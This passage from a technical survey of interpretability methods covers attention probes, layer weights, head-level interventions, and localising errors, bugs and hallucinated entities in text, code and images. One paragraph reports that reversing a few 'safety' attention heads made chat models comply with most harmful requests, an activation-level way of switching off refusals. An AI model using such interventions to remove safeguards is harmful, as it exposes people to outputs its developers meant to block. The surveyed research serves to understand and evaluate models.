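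Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026), in *Gated Concept Adapters*, do report the layer weights. They attach a small module to each selected layer that turns token activations into a short vector of learned concept dimensions, and attention over the tokens combines these into one summary $c^{(\ell)}$ per layer. A further attention step then weights the layers separately for each label $k$, such as "anger", using scores $q_k^{(\ell)}$ computed from the summaries:

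$$a_{k,\ell} = \mathrm{softmax}_\ell\big(q_k^{(\ell)}\big), \qquad \text{output}_k = w_k \cdot \sum_\ell a_{k,\ell}\, c^{(\ell)} + b_k$$

Ranjbar and colleagues compared the average weights in two versions of the model on GoEmotions, a dataset of short texts with 28 labels. When they trained RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, together with the modules, different emotions peaked at early, middle and late layers. When they instead used a RoBERTa that had already been trained on the task and froze it, the weights were sharper and mostly on late layers. Only the second version has a frozen network, and even there the late layers may stand out because the earlier training adapted them to emotions, as Ranjbar and colleagues suggest. The map is therefore weak evidence of where RoBERTa represented emotions before that training.

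Ranjbar and colleagues tested reliance by setting the ten concept dimensions that most supported a label to zero. In the frozen version, this lowered the label's probability by 0.467, compared with 0.003 for the same number of random dimensions. A gap is almost guaranteed because dimensions are selected by their direct contribution to the output, $a_{k,\ell}\, c_j^{(\ell)} w_{k,j}$. The test doesn't check the layer weights, since it removes individual dimensions rather than whole layers. It also leaves RoBERTa's own computation unchanged, so it shows only that the added prediction head depends on these dimensions, which is what Ranjbar and colleagues claim.

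### Why information stays readable

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025), in *From Concepts to Components*, build on a standard description of the transformer, in which every part adds a vector to a running sum. Leaving out normalisation, the activation at one position after layer $\ell$ is

$$r_\ell = r_{\ell-1} + \sum_h a_{\ell,h} + m_\ell$$

where $a_{\ell,h}$ is now the vector that head $h$ adds and $m_\ell$ is the vector from the feed-forward block. Suppose a head in layer 5 of a 26-layer model adds 2 units along a direction that represents French, and nothing later adds or removes anything along it. A probe for that direction then works equally well at every layer from 5 to 26. A layer-mixing probe could put its weight on any of them, and the choice might come down to the random seed.

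The network may use the information at layer 22, or not at all. A concept can also be present in an earlier layer than a probe suggests. If layer 3 holds a concept in a form that a linear probe cannot separate, and layer 9 rearranges it into one that the probe can separate, the probe will first succeed at layer 9. Tenney and colleagues caution that their own method can miss a pattern that is present, and that finding a pattern does not show how the network uses it.

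### Scoring heads against a concept vector

The same sum allows one to examine each head's contribution separately. Su and colleagues first represent the concept as a vector $v_c$, in one of three ways:

- For safety, they subtract the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones. For reasoning, they have no contrasting prompts and use only the average over maths problems.
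- For concepts such as "French" or "dog", they take a direction from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild activations from a few directions at a time.
- For an image class, they use the vector that the classifier compares with its final activation to score that class.

They then run the network on examples $p$ of the concept, compute the cosine similarity between $v_c$ and the vector each head adds, and average over the examples:

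$$\text{score}_{\ell,h} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{p \in D} \cos\big(a_{\ell,h}(p),\, v_c\big)$$

The 3 to 10 heads with the highest scores make up the concept's "module". The method then multiplies the vectors from these heads by a number $s$ while the network runs. Setting $s$ above 1 amplifies the vectors, and setting it to −1 reverses them.

Cosine similarity ignores length, which could select the wrong heads. Let $v_c = (1, 0)$, and suppose that three heads add the following vectors:

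| Head | Vector added | Cosine score | Amount along $v_c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.1 |
| 2 | (3, 3) | 0.71 | 3 |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | −0.71 | −1 |

The total along $v_c$ is 2.1. Reversing head 1, which has the highest score, lowers the total only to 1.9, while reversing head 2 lowers it to −3.9. The intervention is therefore needed to establish that a head matters, because the scores alone don't.

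The interventions changed the models' behaviour, often by a large amount. In the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2b, the "French" module consists of 5 of 208 heads, all in the later layers. Reversing them cut the share of French questions answered in French from 85.35% to 1.66%. Reversing ten "safety" heads in each of three chat models raised the share of harmful requests they complied with from 0% to 71.1% in the first, from 7.0% to 78.0% in the second, and from 8.2% to 84.3% in the third. In an image classifier, suppressing three heads reduced accuracy on the targeted class to 0%, while accuracy on the other classes mostly held up.

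Other results were weaker or less specific. Amplifying a "reasoning" module raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 84.61% to 85.44% on one model and from 54.36% to 56.71% on another, using a scaling factor chosen by search. Reversing the "San Francisco" module led the model to list New York City and London as cities in California, so the heads affected more than one city. When Su and colleagues multiplied modules by 10,000, the model tended to repeat the concept, probably because the scaled vectors outweighed everything else in the sum.

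The choice of vector partly determines which layers the identified heads are in. An image class's vector comes from the end of the network, so comparing heads with it favours those that already express the class in the form it takes there. Su and colleagues found the "tabby cat" heads mainly in the final layers and connect this to the progression in vision models from edges to abstract concepts. But a head in an earlier layer that helped recognise cats along a different direction would get a low score.

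### Scoring heads against a list of words

*Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) describes the concept by a list of words. A language model stores one output vector for each token and predicts tokens by comparing these vectors with its final activation. To score a head for a concept such as countries, the method keeps only the output vectors of country names. It picks the vector that best matches the head's outputs across all examples, finds the best-fitting combination of the vectors picked so far, subtracts it from the outputs, and repeats the search on what is left, typically for 50 rounds. The head's score is the share of the variance in its outputs that the final combination explains.

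Using several directions helps with concepts that take opposite forms. Suppose a head adds (1, 0) for happy texts and (−1, 0) for sad ones. If the two kinds of text are equally common, the head's average cosine similarity with any single "sentiment" vector is zero, yet the vectors for "happy" and "sad" could explain all of its variance. However, the method applies to fewer concepts, because it needs a concept with characteristic words. Like cosine similarity, the share of variance doesn't measure how large the head's output is.

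When Basile and colleagues ran the algorithm with the full vocabulary on Mistral-7B, the top words for one head were "British", "American", "European", "German" and "English". The top words for another head, which they call "Politics", were "COVID", "Soviet", "Obama", "Biden" and "Clinton".

Su and colleagues mainly compare their interventions with other methods of steering or attacking models, so they don't establish how much intervening on other heads in the same layers would have done. Basile and colleagues check this by also reversing, for each set of selected heads, ten random sets with the same number of heads in each layer. In Mistral-7B, reversing 8 selected heads out of 1,024 noticeably lowered scores on trivia questions whose answer is a country. Scores on other questions fell more slowly as more heads were reversed, and reversing random heads had no significant effect. The logit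 lens here scores a head by how strongly its output favours the listed words on average. Reversing heads selected this way lowered scores on both kinds of question equally, so those heads mattered for answering questions but not for countries in particular.

They also selected heads using toxic words and counted toxic answers to two sets of prompts, with 1.00 as the unmodified model's count:

| Prompts | Heads reversed | Head Pursuit | Logit lens | Random |
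|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturally occurring | 8 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1.02 |
| Naturally occurring | 32 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 1.13 |
| Written to provoke | 8 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Written to provoke | 32 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.95 |

Most of the reduction comes from simply using the concept to choose heads, and the more elaborate algorithm does clearly better in only some rows.

In the vision-language model LLaVA, reversing 16 heads removed nearly all colour words from image captions. For example, "a small dachshund wearing a pink sweater" lost the word "pink". Agreement with human captions stayed above 80% of its original level. Multiplying 32 heads by 5 raised the number of colour, sentiment or quantity words by more than 60%. Heads selected on handwritten digits overlapped considerably with those selected on photographs of house numbers. Reversing either set also hurt the recognition of traffic signs,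 many of which show numbers.

### What changing a head can establish

These experiments support a stronger claim than layer weights do, because they measure how changing the frozen network affects its own output. A layer weight reflects what was useful to a probe that the network never uses. The random sets match the selected heads in number and layer but not in output size, so changing the selected heads might have done more damage simply because their outputs are larger. The comparison between country questions and other questions is particularly helpful here, because larger outputs alone would not explain why answers about countries were damaged more than the rest.

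However, reversing a head changes a concept's total more than removing the head does. If a head adds 1 unit of a concept to a total of 1.5, removing it leaves 0.5, while reversing it leaves −0.5, which pushes against the concept in a way the network might never do by itself. A large effect from reversal therefore shows that the heads can control the behaviour, but not that the network normally depends on them to that degree.

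The effect also does not identify the step at which the network computes the concept. The late "French" heads may carry out a choice of language already made in earlier layers. The "safety" heads might help the model recognise a harmful request or refuse it, and reversing them would produce compliance in either case.

A list of heads also doesn't locate the concept in the input. Basile and colleagues average each head's output over the tokens of a question or the patches of an image before scoring it, and they rescale the selected heads at every position. They suggest rescaling heads only at particular positions, such as the image patches, as future work.

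## How well the scores find the right place in text and code

If people have marked the right place, researchers can measure how often a map finds it. They usually train a model on coarse labels, such as "this sentence contains a grammatical error", and use marks on single words or lines only to grade the map. For text, this is called zero-shot sequence labelling because the model must label every word without having seen any word labels.

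### Words in a sentence

In *Zero-Shot Sequence Labeling*, Rei and Søgaard (2018) trained an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sentence word by word, to classify whole sentences. They then compared its scores with word labels on four datasets covering grammatical errors, expressions of uncertainty and sentiment. Attention found the marked words more accurately than gradients did, and sometimes rivalled a network trained on the word labels. The LSTM was not frozen, so training could adapt its activations to the attention layer.

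Their attention layer first gives each word a score $\tilde a_i$ between 0 and 1 that does not depend on the other words, and only then divides by the total:

$$\tilde a_i = \mathrm{sigmoid}(s_i), \qquad a_i = \frac{\tilde a_i}{\sum_k \tilde a_k}$$

The classifier uses $a_i$, but the map uses $\tilde a_i$ and marks words that score above 0.5. These scores can all be low in a flawless sentence, whereas softmax weights must sum to 1. Two extra terms in the loss push the lowest $\tilde a_i$ of each sentence towards 0 and the highest towards the sentence's label. The second term expresses the standard assumption of multiple instance learning, $Y = \max_k y_k$, as a loss.

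*Zero-shot Sequence Labeling for Transformer-based Sentence Classifiers* (Bujel, Yannakoudakis and Rei, 2021) puts the same layer on top of RoBERTa and fine-tunes the two together, so this network was not frozen either. FCE and BEA 2019 contain essays, mostly by learners of English, with grammatical errors marked. CoNLL 2010 has marked expressions of uncertainty such as "may" and "seems". The table gives mean average precision, which is 100 if every marked word ranks above every unmarked word in its sentence. A sentence whose only marked word ranks second counts as 50.

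| Method | FCE | BEA 2019 | CoNLL 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 34.0 | 27.0 | 14.2 |
| LIME (masks words and watches the output) | 37.9 | 31.4 | 78.4 |
| RoBERTa's best attention head | 48.0 | 40.6 | 79.8 |
| Rei and Søgaard's LSTM | 48.6 | 31.7 | 87.8 |
| The same attention layer on RoBERTa | 48.9 | 35.8 | 20.0 |
| The same, with squared scores | 53.9 | 41.1 | 91.2 |

On CoNLL 2010, replacing the LSTM with RoBERTa, a much stronger network, lowered the score from 87.8 to 20.0, not far above random. The attention layer gave high scores to most words in the sentence. Bujel and colleagues explain that RoBERTa's own attention has already spread the information over all the positions before it reaches the added layer, so scoring the word "may" above its neighbours would do little to improve the prediction. The extra loss terms do not prevent this because they constrain only the highest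 and lowest score in each sentence. In an uncertain sentence of 20 words, 19 could score 1 and the last 0 without any penalty from either term.

To fix this, they square the scores before dividing by the total. If one word scores 0.9 and nine others score 0.3, the first word's share of the weighted sum rises from 25% to 50%. This increases the penalty for scoring the wrong words highly. Squaring raised the result on CoNLL 2010 to 91.2, while F1 on classifying whole sentences rose only from 86.3 to 87.2.

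Grammatical errors were harder to find. On FCE, the squared version found 85% of the wrong words, but only 21% of the words it marked were wrong, compared with 15% of all words. These figures imply it marked about 62% of the text. In one printed example, the high scores fall on the half of the sentence that contains the errors without singling out the wrong words. On CoNLL 2010, where fewer than 1% of words are labelled as signalling uncertainty, it found 79% of them, and 59% of the words it marked had that label. The difference is likely because a few particular words often signal uncertainty by themselves, whereas a word is usually ungrammatical only in combination with others.

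RoBERTa's own attention did surprisingly well on the learner essays, but Bujel and colleagues used word labels to choose the best head. The squared attention layer needs no word labels, even to set its threshold.

### Lines in a program

*WELL* (2023) fine-tunes a language model to tell buggy programs from clean ones, then uses the attention in the model's last layer to locate the bugs. With CodeBERT, a relative of BERT trained on code, it detected and correctly located 79.74% of bugs on average over three datasets of artificial bugs. On VarMisuse, where the bug is a wrongly used variable, the figure was 92.28%. Programs written by students were harder. The top-ranked line was faulty in just over 29% of them, and at least one of the top ten lines was faulty in 85%.

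Stein and colleagues keep the language model frozen and train one new transformer layer, the Bug Attention Probe, on its activations. They use models from Meta's Llama-3.2 family, and their only training labels are "buggy" and "clean". The best-performing version uses an 11-billion-parameter Llama model and a probe with 32 attention heads. In the probe, the program's last token attends to all the tokens, and a small network uses the result to predict the label. The line scores are the sums of attention weights described earlier.

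Training doesn't force the probe to attend to the bug. The last token's activation already contains information from the whole program, and the last token can attend to itself. A probe could put all its weight there, classify programs quite well, and still mark the last line every time, so experiments are needed to determine whether the map finds bugs.

Stein and colleagues tested the Bug Attention Probe on eight datasets in Python, Java and C. The table shows top-1 accuracy, the share of buggy programs in which the highest-ranked line is a buggy one. The linear probe is their baseline without attention. WELL and GridLoc, the older attention probe, use the same kinds of labels as the Bug Attention Probe. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, gets the program and a request to name the suspicious lines.

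| Dataset | Chance | GPT-4o | Linear probe | GridLoc | WELL on CodeBERT | Bug Attention Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects4J (real Java bugs) | 0.144 | 0.249 | 0.279 | 0.291 | 0.090 | 0.334 |
| GitHub-Python (syntax) | 0.100 | 0.375 | 0.373 | 0.498 | 0.575 | 0.575 |
| GitHub-Java (syntax) | 0.134 | 0.365 | 0.300 | 0.206 | 0.532 | 0.568 |
| DeepFix (syntax, students' C) | 0.038 | 0.097 | 0.140 | 0.332 | 0.129 | 0.481 |
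| TSSB (small Python bugs) | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.202 | 0.262 | 0.094 | 0.237 |
| ManySStuBs4J (small Java bugs) | 0.124 | 0.240 | 0.235 | 0.339 | 0.111 | 0.291 |
| Juliet-Java (security flaws) | 0.025 | 0.009 | 0.048 | 0.158 | 0.216 | 0.096 |
| Juliet-C (security flaws) | 0.058 | 0.026 | 0.043 | 0.039 | 0.059 | 0.217 |
| Average | 0.087 | 0.181 | 0.202 | 0.266 | 0.226 | 0.350 |

With only coarse labels and a frozen network, the probe finds the right line about four times as often as chance, although its top line is still wrong in almost two programs out of three. On Defects4J, it also beat methods that run the program's tests, the best of which scored 0.218.

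The probe's lead over GridLoc comes mostly from syntax errors. On the three syntax datasets, the probe averages 0.541 and GridLoc 0.345. On the other five, the probe averages 0.235 and GridLoc 0.218. Programmers need a probe least for syntax errors, because a compiler detects them, even if the line it reports isn't always the one to change.

GridLoc did better than the Bug Attention Probe on both datasets of small bugs, though by margins about as large as the error bars. On Juliet-Java, the probe scored 0.096, lower than GridLoc (0.158) and WELL (0.216). Juliet-Java has the longest programs of the eight datasets, averaging 62.5 lines.

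Stein and colleagues report a 34.6% gain over the strongest baseline, GridLoc, both in the abstract and in that of the version published at NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference, but the averages in the table give 31.6%. The difference may come from truncating GridLoc's average from 0.266 to 0.26, which yields 34.6%. The probe finds about 8 more bugs per 100 programs than GridLoc does. The stated gain of 93.4% over GPT-4o matches the table.

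The comparison with chance and with prompting is less clear than the one between probes, for two reasons. First, summed attention favours long lines, and none of the baselines ranks lines by length. GridLoc and the linear probe score lines the same way, so they share any advantage this brings, but random guessing and GPT-4o do not. Second, GPT-4o dates from 2024. Stein and colleagues found that the probe always beat prompting the model it was trained on, but by less as the model grew, which is a reason to doubt that the result carries over to much stronger models. The probe's advantage is clearest for small models. On a one-billion-parameter Llama model, it scored 0.282 on Defects4J, more than any of the prompted models, several of which have about 70 billion parameters.

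### New bugs and longer programs

For Defects4J, Stein and colleagues trained on nine tenths of the data and tested on the remaining tenth, repeating this ten times. They had divided each buggy file into methods, the named blocks of code in a Java program, so methods from the same file could appear in both the training and test data. A better test used 437 buggy methods from a later release of Defects4J, which none of the probes had seen in training.

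| Method | Older bugs, top-1 | New bugs, top-1 | New bugs, top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.144 | 0.166 | 0.512 |
| Linear probe | 0.279 | 0.156 | 0.557 |
| GridLoc | 0.291 | 0.165 | 0.512 |
| GPT-4o | 0.249 | 0.181 | 0.579 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | 0.269 | 0.215 | 0.528 |
| Bug Attention Probe | 0.334 | 0.246 | 0.583 |

The linear probe and GridLoc fell to chance on the new bugs, so whatever they had learned about the location of the older ones did not apply. The Bug Attention Probe stayed above chance, but its margin shrank from 0.190 to 0.080. With 437 cases, the standard error of its 0.246 score is about 0.02, so its margin over chance is unlikely to be luck, but its lead over the prompted Llama model could be. When each method may name five lines, the Bug Attention Probe and GPT-4o score about the same, and random guessing succeeds in half the cases.

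Prompted models also did worse on the new bugs, even though the experiment didn't train them on the old ones. So the new bugs may be harder, or the models may have seen the old ones in their training data, since Defects4J has been public for years. Either way, 0.246 is the better estimate of how well the probe would do on unfamiliar Java code.

Code length matters even more. On Defects4J methods of 10 to 50 lines, the probe did better than prompting, but from 60 lines on, every technique Stein and colleagues tried was close to random. The probe may do worse on long programs because its softmax weights are spread over more tokens. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the prompted models failed at the same length without using a probe's weights. Long methods also have more correct lines that could be flagged by mistake, and their bugs may be more complicated.

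Many real bugs span several lines. Stein and colleagues tested these separately on Defects4J methods with at least two buggy lines, measuring how many of the top-ranked lines were buggy. For the top two, the probe scored 0.289, the best prompted model 0.250 and chance 0.201. For the top five, the scores were 0.367, 0.359 and 0.297. The probe did only slightly better than the best prompted model, although ranking every line in a single pass should suit it to such bugs.

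### Why the same map failed on Llama

Stein and colleagues also ran WELL on Llama-3.2-11B, a far larger model than CodeBERT. WELL's average accuracy dropped from 0.226 to 0.067, which is below chance. It found no bugs in DeepFix or either Juliet dataset, because the map almost always ranked the first line of the program highest.

In CodeBERT, each position receives information from positions on both sides, while in Llama each position receives it only from itself and earlier ones. Stein and colleagues point to this difference but do not test it. It suggests an attention sink at Llama's first token, which every later position can attend to. Fine-tuning might have changed this attention pattern, but Stein and colleagues only had the resources to fine-tune Llama with low-rank adapters (LoRA), which add a small number of trainable parameters and leave the original ones unchanged. A model fine-tuned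 this way can learn to classify programs while its last layer still attends mostly to the first token.

The Bug Attention Probe scored 0.350 with the same Llama model and labels. So the activations did contain usable information about where bugs are, but WELL was reading it from the wrong place. Llama's last attention layer learned its weights to predict the next token, and fine-tuning only adjusted them. The probe's attention layer is new and is trained only to distinguish buggy programs from clean ones.

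WELL on Llama scored 0.236 on Defects4J, well above chance and close to GPT-4o's 0.249. If it chose the first line as consistently there as elsewhere, the first line must be one of the buggy lines in nearly a quarter of the methods. Always choosing the first line is therefore a better baseline than chance for testing a map on this dataset. The Bug Attention Probe's 0.334 beats that baseline by about 0.10, compared with 0.19 for chance.

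### Labels closer to the target

In a comparison by Stein and colleagues, the Bug Attention Probe, which is trained on coarse labels, scored far higher than LLMAO, which trains an adapter on labelled lines and averaged 0.126 on Llama-3.2-11B. They blame the quality of the line labels, which are scarce in some datasets and noisy in others. But LLMAO was designed for a different family of language models, CodeGen, and with a CodeGen model it scored 0.223 on Defects4J, compared with 0.144 with Llama. The comparison changes the method along with the labels, so it isn't evidence that coarse labels are better.

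Single-token labels can mark an error before a network's activations can reflect it. In the false statement "A cube has eight faces", an annotator would probably mark "eight", since changing it to "six" corrects the sentence. But when a language model reading from left to right reaches "eight", the sentence could still continue with "corners". The activation at "faces" is the first that can reflect the error, so even a probe with perfect access to the network's computations would place the error one word later than the annotator. The same can happen in code, where a variable's wrong starting value may only become a mistake once a later line uses it.

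*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) labels short stretches of text instead of single tokens. Several language models wrote long answers full of factual claims. Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, then marked entities such as names, dates and citations in those answers and searched the web to decide which were invented. A linear probe on the frozen model gives every token $i$ a probability $p_i$ of belonging to an invented entity.

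If every token of an invented entity counted as equally wrong, the probe would have to flag words that are fine. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the last digits are false. Obeso and colleagues therefore combine two losses, where $y_s$ is the label of the marked stretch $s$, and CE is the cross-entropy loss:

$$(1-\omega)\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{CE}(y_i, p_i) \;+\; \omega \sum_s \mathrm{CE}\big(y_s, \max_{i \in s} p_i\big)$$

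The first term is computed for each token separately and gives tokens inside entities ten times the weight of others. The second, the span-max loss, uses only the highest probability within each entity. Suppose an invented date has three tokens with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. Before weighting, the first term gives a loss of 4.02 for these tokens, mostly because the first two probabilities are low. The second gives 0.11, because one high probability is enough. For a real date with the same three probabilities, the second term gives a loss of 2.30, and training can reduce it only by lowering the highest probability. During training, $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1, so the probe first learns from every token and then concentrates on the token with the highest probability in each entity.

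The span-max loss is also multiple instance learning, with an entity as the bag and its tokens as the instances. The labels are still coarse, but each bag holds a few tokens instead of a whole text, so there are far fewer wrong tokens to pick.

On Llama-3.3-70B, the linear probe distinguished invented entities from real ones with an AUC of 0.87. Semantic entropy, which samples several continuations and measures how much their meanings differ, reached 0.71. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of real entities, the probe detected 65% of invented ones. Adding low-rank adapters raised the AUC to 0.90 and the detection rate to 72%, but the adapters change the network, so it is no longer frozen. Some of the remaining errors may come from incorrect labels. A person who checked 50 entities agreed with Claude's labels on 84% of them, and in a test with planted errors, Claude found 81% of the errors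 but also flagged 16% of the unaltered entities.

The AUC of 0.87 can't be compared directly with the bug probe's top-1 accuracy of 0.350, because the two figures measure different tasks. The bug probe has to pick one line out of a whole program. Obeso and colleagues compute the AUC only over entities that Claude has already marked, so their probe has to classify candidates but doesn't have to find them. A probe that also gave high scores to every "the" and "of" between the entities would have the same AUC, but its scores would be useless for locating entities. The single-token term discourages such scores early in training, but its weight falls to zero by the end.

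Some false statements contain no invented entity. In "Marie Curie discovered penicillin", the person and the drug are both real, but the relation between them is false. Obeso and colleagues describe such errors as the main limitation of their approach. Claude sometimes marked a whole phrase or clause in these cases, which keeps the error in the data but locates it less precisely.

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, add the missing search step. They train two attention-based probes on a frozen Google model, Gemma-3-12B. The first predicts whether each token belongs to the same checkable claim as the token before it, which divides the text into candidates. The second predicts from the activations across each candidate whether the claim is false. They report that they needed both steps to get reliable probes. They call the first step localisation. It finds both true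 and false claims, so its accuracy alone does not measure how well the two probes together locate errors.

### Inferring location from detection

Many papers on attention probes never test whether the attention finds the relevant places in a text. They take the probe's good classification as a sign that it does. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (Miftakhova and Zaytsev, 2026) is a recent example. It uses a probe to predict, before a language model starts answering a question, whether the answer will be wrong. The probe has one query, which attends over the frozen model's activations on the prompt.

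On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, this probe reached an AUC of 76.95 out of 100 with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 58.64 for a linear probe on the average activation. The AUC rose to 80.15 when Miftakhova and Zaytsev sampled ten answers to each question and trained the probe on the share that were wrong, rather than on whether a single answer was wrong. They think the advantage over averaging is consistent with attention picking out the prompt positions most informative about the risk of error.

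The result is consistent with that view, but also with others. The prompts end the same way for every question, and the last activation has received information from everything before it. A probe that always attended to the end of the prompt could therefore beat averaging by a wide margin, yet its map would look the same for every question. A linear probe on the last token alone would be a simple way to check this, but the linear baseline averages over all tokens. The evaluation doesn't use word labels or any other record of the right place.

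The attention probe's advantage also varies. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the linear probe beat the basic attention probe on Qwen2.5-3B, 56.91 to 54.41. On the multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro, the linear probe scored 63.89 on the same model and the attention probe scored 50.00. An attention probe can reproduce an averaging probe, so a score of 50 suggests that training failed, not that the information was missing. Miftakhova and Zaytsev suggest that attention stops helping when the answer is a single token, as in multiple-choice and yes/no questions. Yet on the yes/no questions of BoolQ, attention led by 22 points on Qwen2.5-3B and by 2 on Qwen2.5-7B. If the lead came from finding the informative words in a question, it probably would not differ so much between two related models given the same questions.

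The experiments with known locations show that a detection score is a poor guide to the map's accuracy. Squaring the attention scores in RoBERTa changed the sentence classification score by only one point but turned a nearly random map into a good one. For the risk of a wrong answer, it is unclear what a correct map would be, because the risk depends on what the language model has learned as well as on the question. A first test could use questions whose difficulty has a known source. For example, one could replace a famous name in an easy question with an obscure one and check whether the attention moves to the name.

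## How well the scores find the right place in images and tissue slides

Many image datasets include boxes or outlines that people have drawn around objects, tumours or lesions. Researchers can use these to grade an attribution map of an image, just as they use marked words to grade an attribution map of a sentence.

### Class activation mapping

The usual baseline for image maps needs no attention layer. Zhou and colleagues introduced class activation mapping in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2016), for image classifiers that average the last layer's activations over all locations and pass the average to a linear classifier. With $n$ locations, activations $h_i$ and classifier weights $w_c$ for class $c$, the output for that class, leaving out any bias, is

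$$s_c = w_c \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_i h_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_c \cdot h_i$$

The map gives location $i$ the score $w_c \cdot h_i$. If four locations score 8, 1, 0 and −1, the output is their average, 2, mostly because of the first location. These scores are the values $u_i$ of a probe that gives every position the same weight, and they can be positive or negative. Each class has its own map, so a photograph of a dog beside a bicycle has different maps for "dog" and "bicycle". Grad-CAM, which Zhang and colleagues adapted to tissue slides, extends the method to networks with a more complex classifier after the averaging.

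Class activation maps tend to mark only the part of an object that best distinguishes its class, such as a dog's head. Whether that counts as an error depends on how one grades the map.

### Boxes, attention mass and patch rankings

One can compare a map with a hand-drawn box by thresholding the map, drawing the tightest box around what remains, and dividing the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. The map counts as correct if this ratio reaches a chosen minimum, often 0.5. A simpler measure, attention mass, adds up the attention weights inside the hand-drawn box.

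These two measures can give very different scores. Suppose a dog's box is 100 by 100 pixels and all the attention falls on a 50 by 40 pixel area of the dog's head. The attention mass is 1, the best possible score, but the overlap is only 0.2. Attention mass is better for checking whether the attention is on the dog, and overlap for checking whether the map could outline it. Attention mass also needs a baseline, because a map with equal weights everywhere scores the box's share of the image, which is 0.6 if the box fills 60% of the photograph.

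For tissue slides, researchers often rank patches by score and compute the AUC. The AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, but it can be very high even when a map produces many false positives. For example, a slide might have 10,000 patches, 100 of them tumour. A threshold that catches 90 of the tumour patches and 5% of the healthy ones would mark 585 patches, 495 of them healthy.

### Tuning with location labels

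After 2016, much of the research on locating objects from image labels tried to make class activation maps cover more of the object. Researchers chose the new methods' settings by checking the maps against bounding boxes, even though the methods were meant to work without them. In *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (2020), Choe, Oh and colleagues tuned every method on the same small set of images with boxes, kept separate from the test images. Under this protocol, the five recent methods they tested were not much better than class activation mapping. Training a model directly on the small set of boxes worked better than using the boxes to tune any of these methods.

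The attention maps described earlier have the same problem whenever someone uses location labels to pick the best head. A map produced this way may be accurate, but it doesn't show what coarse labels can do alone.

Choe and colleagues' revised measure, MaxBoxAccV2, averages the share of correctly located images over minimum overlaps of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. For each method, it uses the map threshold that works best across the whole dataset. Choosing this threshold still uses the boxes, but every method benefits in the same way.

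### Attention probes on frozen image networks

*Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* uses this measure to test efficient probing, the probe with several learned queries and no key matrix. The probe learns from ImageNet's class labels while the image networks stay frozen. The probe's map is the unweighted average of all its queries' attention maps, so there is no head to select. The paper compares this map with the last layer's attention from the summary token.

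| Frozen network | Probe's classification accuracy (%) | Box score, network's own attention | Box score, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE, small | 64.6 | 46.0 | 58.5 |
| SimMIM | 65.1 | 45.2 | 60.0 |
| MAE, base | 75.6 | 54.2 | 60.4 |
| iBOT | 79.2 | 57.6 | 63.7 |
| MAE, large | 79.3 | 46.9 | 61.2 |
| BEiTv2 | 81.7 | 47.0 | 61.2 |
| SigLIP | 86.1 | 44.0 | 44.2 |

The probe's maps score 58.5 on average, compared with 48.7 for the networks' own attention. As with the bug probe and WELL on Llama, a new attention layer trained on the task finds the right place more often than the existing attention.

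It is less clear how much of the gain comes from attention. The paper describes the test as unsupervised, but the probe has learned from class labels, while networks such as MAE and SimMIM learned by filling in hidden parts of images. A linear classifier on the average of the same frozen patches would also learn from class labels, and it would provide class activation maps without further training. Those maps would be the natural baseline, and a stronger one than the summary token's attention.

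In the first six rows, probes that classify better also tend to locate the concept better. The exception is SigLIP, which was trained on images with captions. Its probe classifies best of the seven but has by far the worst map. The probe may be attending to patches that hold information about the whole image, like the artefact patches in DINOv2. One could test this by checking whether the map's peaks fall on patches with unusually long activation vectors.

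### Which queries matter for accuracy

The same paper also compares where each query's attention is with how much that query contributes to classification accuracy. For each query, it averages the attention mass inside the box and the entropy of the weights over ImageNet's validation images. Entropy is low when a few patches hold most of the attention. The paper then replaces that query's weights with equal weights, leaves the other queries alone, and records how far accuracy falls. Accuracy falls further when the replaced weights had more mass inside the box and lower entropy. The pattern holds for several kinds of attention probe, and for efficient probing with shorter output vectors.

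This is decent evidence that attention probes don't succeed mainly by relying on backgrounds, for instance by recognising a fish from the water. If they did, the queries that matter most should have much of their attention outside the box.

However, part of the correlation follows from the test itself. If a query's weights are already equal, equalizing them causes no loss, and its attention mass is just the box's share of the image. The sharper a query's attention, the more equalizing its weights changes the classifier's input, so low entropy should go with large losses even if the sharp queries attended to the wrong things. The relation with attention mass is more informative, because equalizing the weights of a sharp query that attended to the background could also cause a large loss.

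The correlation also compares queries, not images. If a query puts 90% of its attention inside the box in four fifths of the images and 10% in the rest, its average is 74%. That looks good in the plot, but someone with a single map doesn't know which group the image belongs to. The average also doesn't show whether the classifier was right on the images where the attention was inside the box. Validating individual maps would require comparing each query's effect on images where it attends to the object with its effect on images where it doesn't.

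Attention that falls inside the box may still cover only part of the object. The queries tend to specialise, with one falling on tails, another on beaks and another on feet across many images. The paper measures this specialisation as one minus the average cosine similarity between the queries' maps. The result is 0.65 for efficient probing on the base MAE network, compared with at most 0.37 for the heads in that network's own layers. A query that always falls on the beak would have a high attention mass but a low overlap with the bird's box, so averaging the queries' maps helps to locate the whole bird.

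### Example maps in the first medical studies

In medicine, the location is often as important as the label, because a doctor who receives a diagnosis wants to see the tissue that supports it. Early evidence that high attention scores mark this tissue was mostly pictures.

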